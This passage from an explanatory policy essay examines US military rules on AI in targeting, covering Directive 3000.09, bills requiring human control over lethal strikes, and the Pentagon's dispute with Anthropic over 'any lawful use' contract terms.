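The Pentagon's main directive on autonomy, 3000.09, covers autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons but not software that analyses intelligence, recommends targets or ranks plans, according to Rosen and Anderson-Samways in *AI Decision Support Systems*. They say policymakers have paid little attention to such software on the assumption that it preserves human judgment. The overtrust experiments, in which machines played this advisory role, contradict that assumption. SIPRI (2025), a peace research institute in Stockholm, likewise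 found that both autonomous weapons and decision-support systems affect the human role in targeting.

The directive's requirement of "appropriate levels of human judgment" appears to remain in force. In March, Human Rights Watch's *US Military's Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026) said that the department's January AI memo had apparently removed the requirement, but Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (2026) still described it as existing policy in July. Because the requirement is policy rather than law, the department can change it without a vote in Congress. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), an advocacy group, points out that federal law does not clearly prevent AI-enabled weapons from selecting and killing people without real human control.

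Some officials consider the existing law of war sufficient. In a Senate hearing, a Pentagon official named Marks said that any system the department buys must comply with it. Senator Mark Kelly replied that the law might not be clear about autonomous systems and that Congress should create a framework, according to the Office of Senator Kelly. The law of war already forbids attacks on civilians and requires precautions, whoever or whatever chooses the target, but it does not specify how much time an officer must have to examine a machine's recommendation.

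One of two proposals from lawmakers to fill this gap is in the House Armed Services Committee's version of the 2027 defence bill. It would have the Pentagon extend Directive 3000.09 to mission planning, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*. This could bring decision-support systems under the rules for the first time.

The other proposal is the Human Authority over Autonomous Weapons Act, which two Democrats and a Republican introduced in the House on 17 July 2026. The sponsors promise "meaningful human oversight or a human decision-maker in the loop" for every intentionally lethal strike (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Beyer, Barrett, Jacobs Introduce Bipartisan Legislation Requiring Human Control Over Autonomous Weapons*, 2026). The bill's wording, as Axios quotes it, is "human oversight, approval, or a human-in-the-loop",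 and the "or" could allow the Pentagon to comply with a quick approval.

A more demanding part of the bill would require commanders, for five years, to verify AI-generated targets with a source that does not use AI. This would give officers the independent check that Holbrook and colleagues' participants lacked. It would work only if the other source was current, since an old database that wrongly listed a school as a military building would confirm the error. The rule also would not cover targets that came from such a database rather than from AI. Requiring a recent image of every fixed target, whether a person or a machine proposed it, would solve both problems. The bill exempts missile defence, where the target is a missile and there is often no time for such checks.

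### The dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic

Companies that supply AI can also try to restrict its role. According to Axios, tensions between Anthropic and the Pentagon grew after the military used AI in the raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in early 2026. Anthropic had limited the use of its models for autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. Human Rights Watch reports that the company refused to support weapons that select and attack targets without human involvement.

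On 27 February, Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the department to designate Anthropic a "supply chain risk", a label for suppliers that could endanger military systems. He quickly signed an agreement with its competitor OpenAI, which accepted the government's new requirement to allow "any lawful use" of its products.

The Pentagon's position has some merit, because voters can remove a government but not the managers of a private company. A supplier that could forbid lawful operations might also withdraw an important tool during a war. But a developer may know better than a general where its model fails, and selling a model for a task it cannot do safely would be reckless. An engineer's warning that a model is unreliable at choosing targets deserves to be taken seriously even if that use is legal.

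Federal law does not clearly reserve lethal decisions for humans, so a contract that allows "any lawful use" of a model leaves the model's role mostly to Pentagon policy, which the Pentagon can rewrite. The contract could instead specify which decisions the model may recommend, what evidence the officer must see and which tests the model must pass before its role expands.

Anthropic's limit on autonomous weapons would not have done this either. The war against Iran began the day after Hegseth's order, and the military used Anthropic's model Claude within the Maven targeting system. Humans still formally approved the targets, so Claude's role was advisory, and the company's ban on fully autonomous weapons did not cover it.
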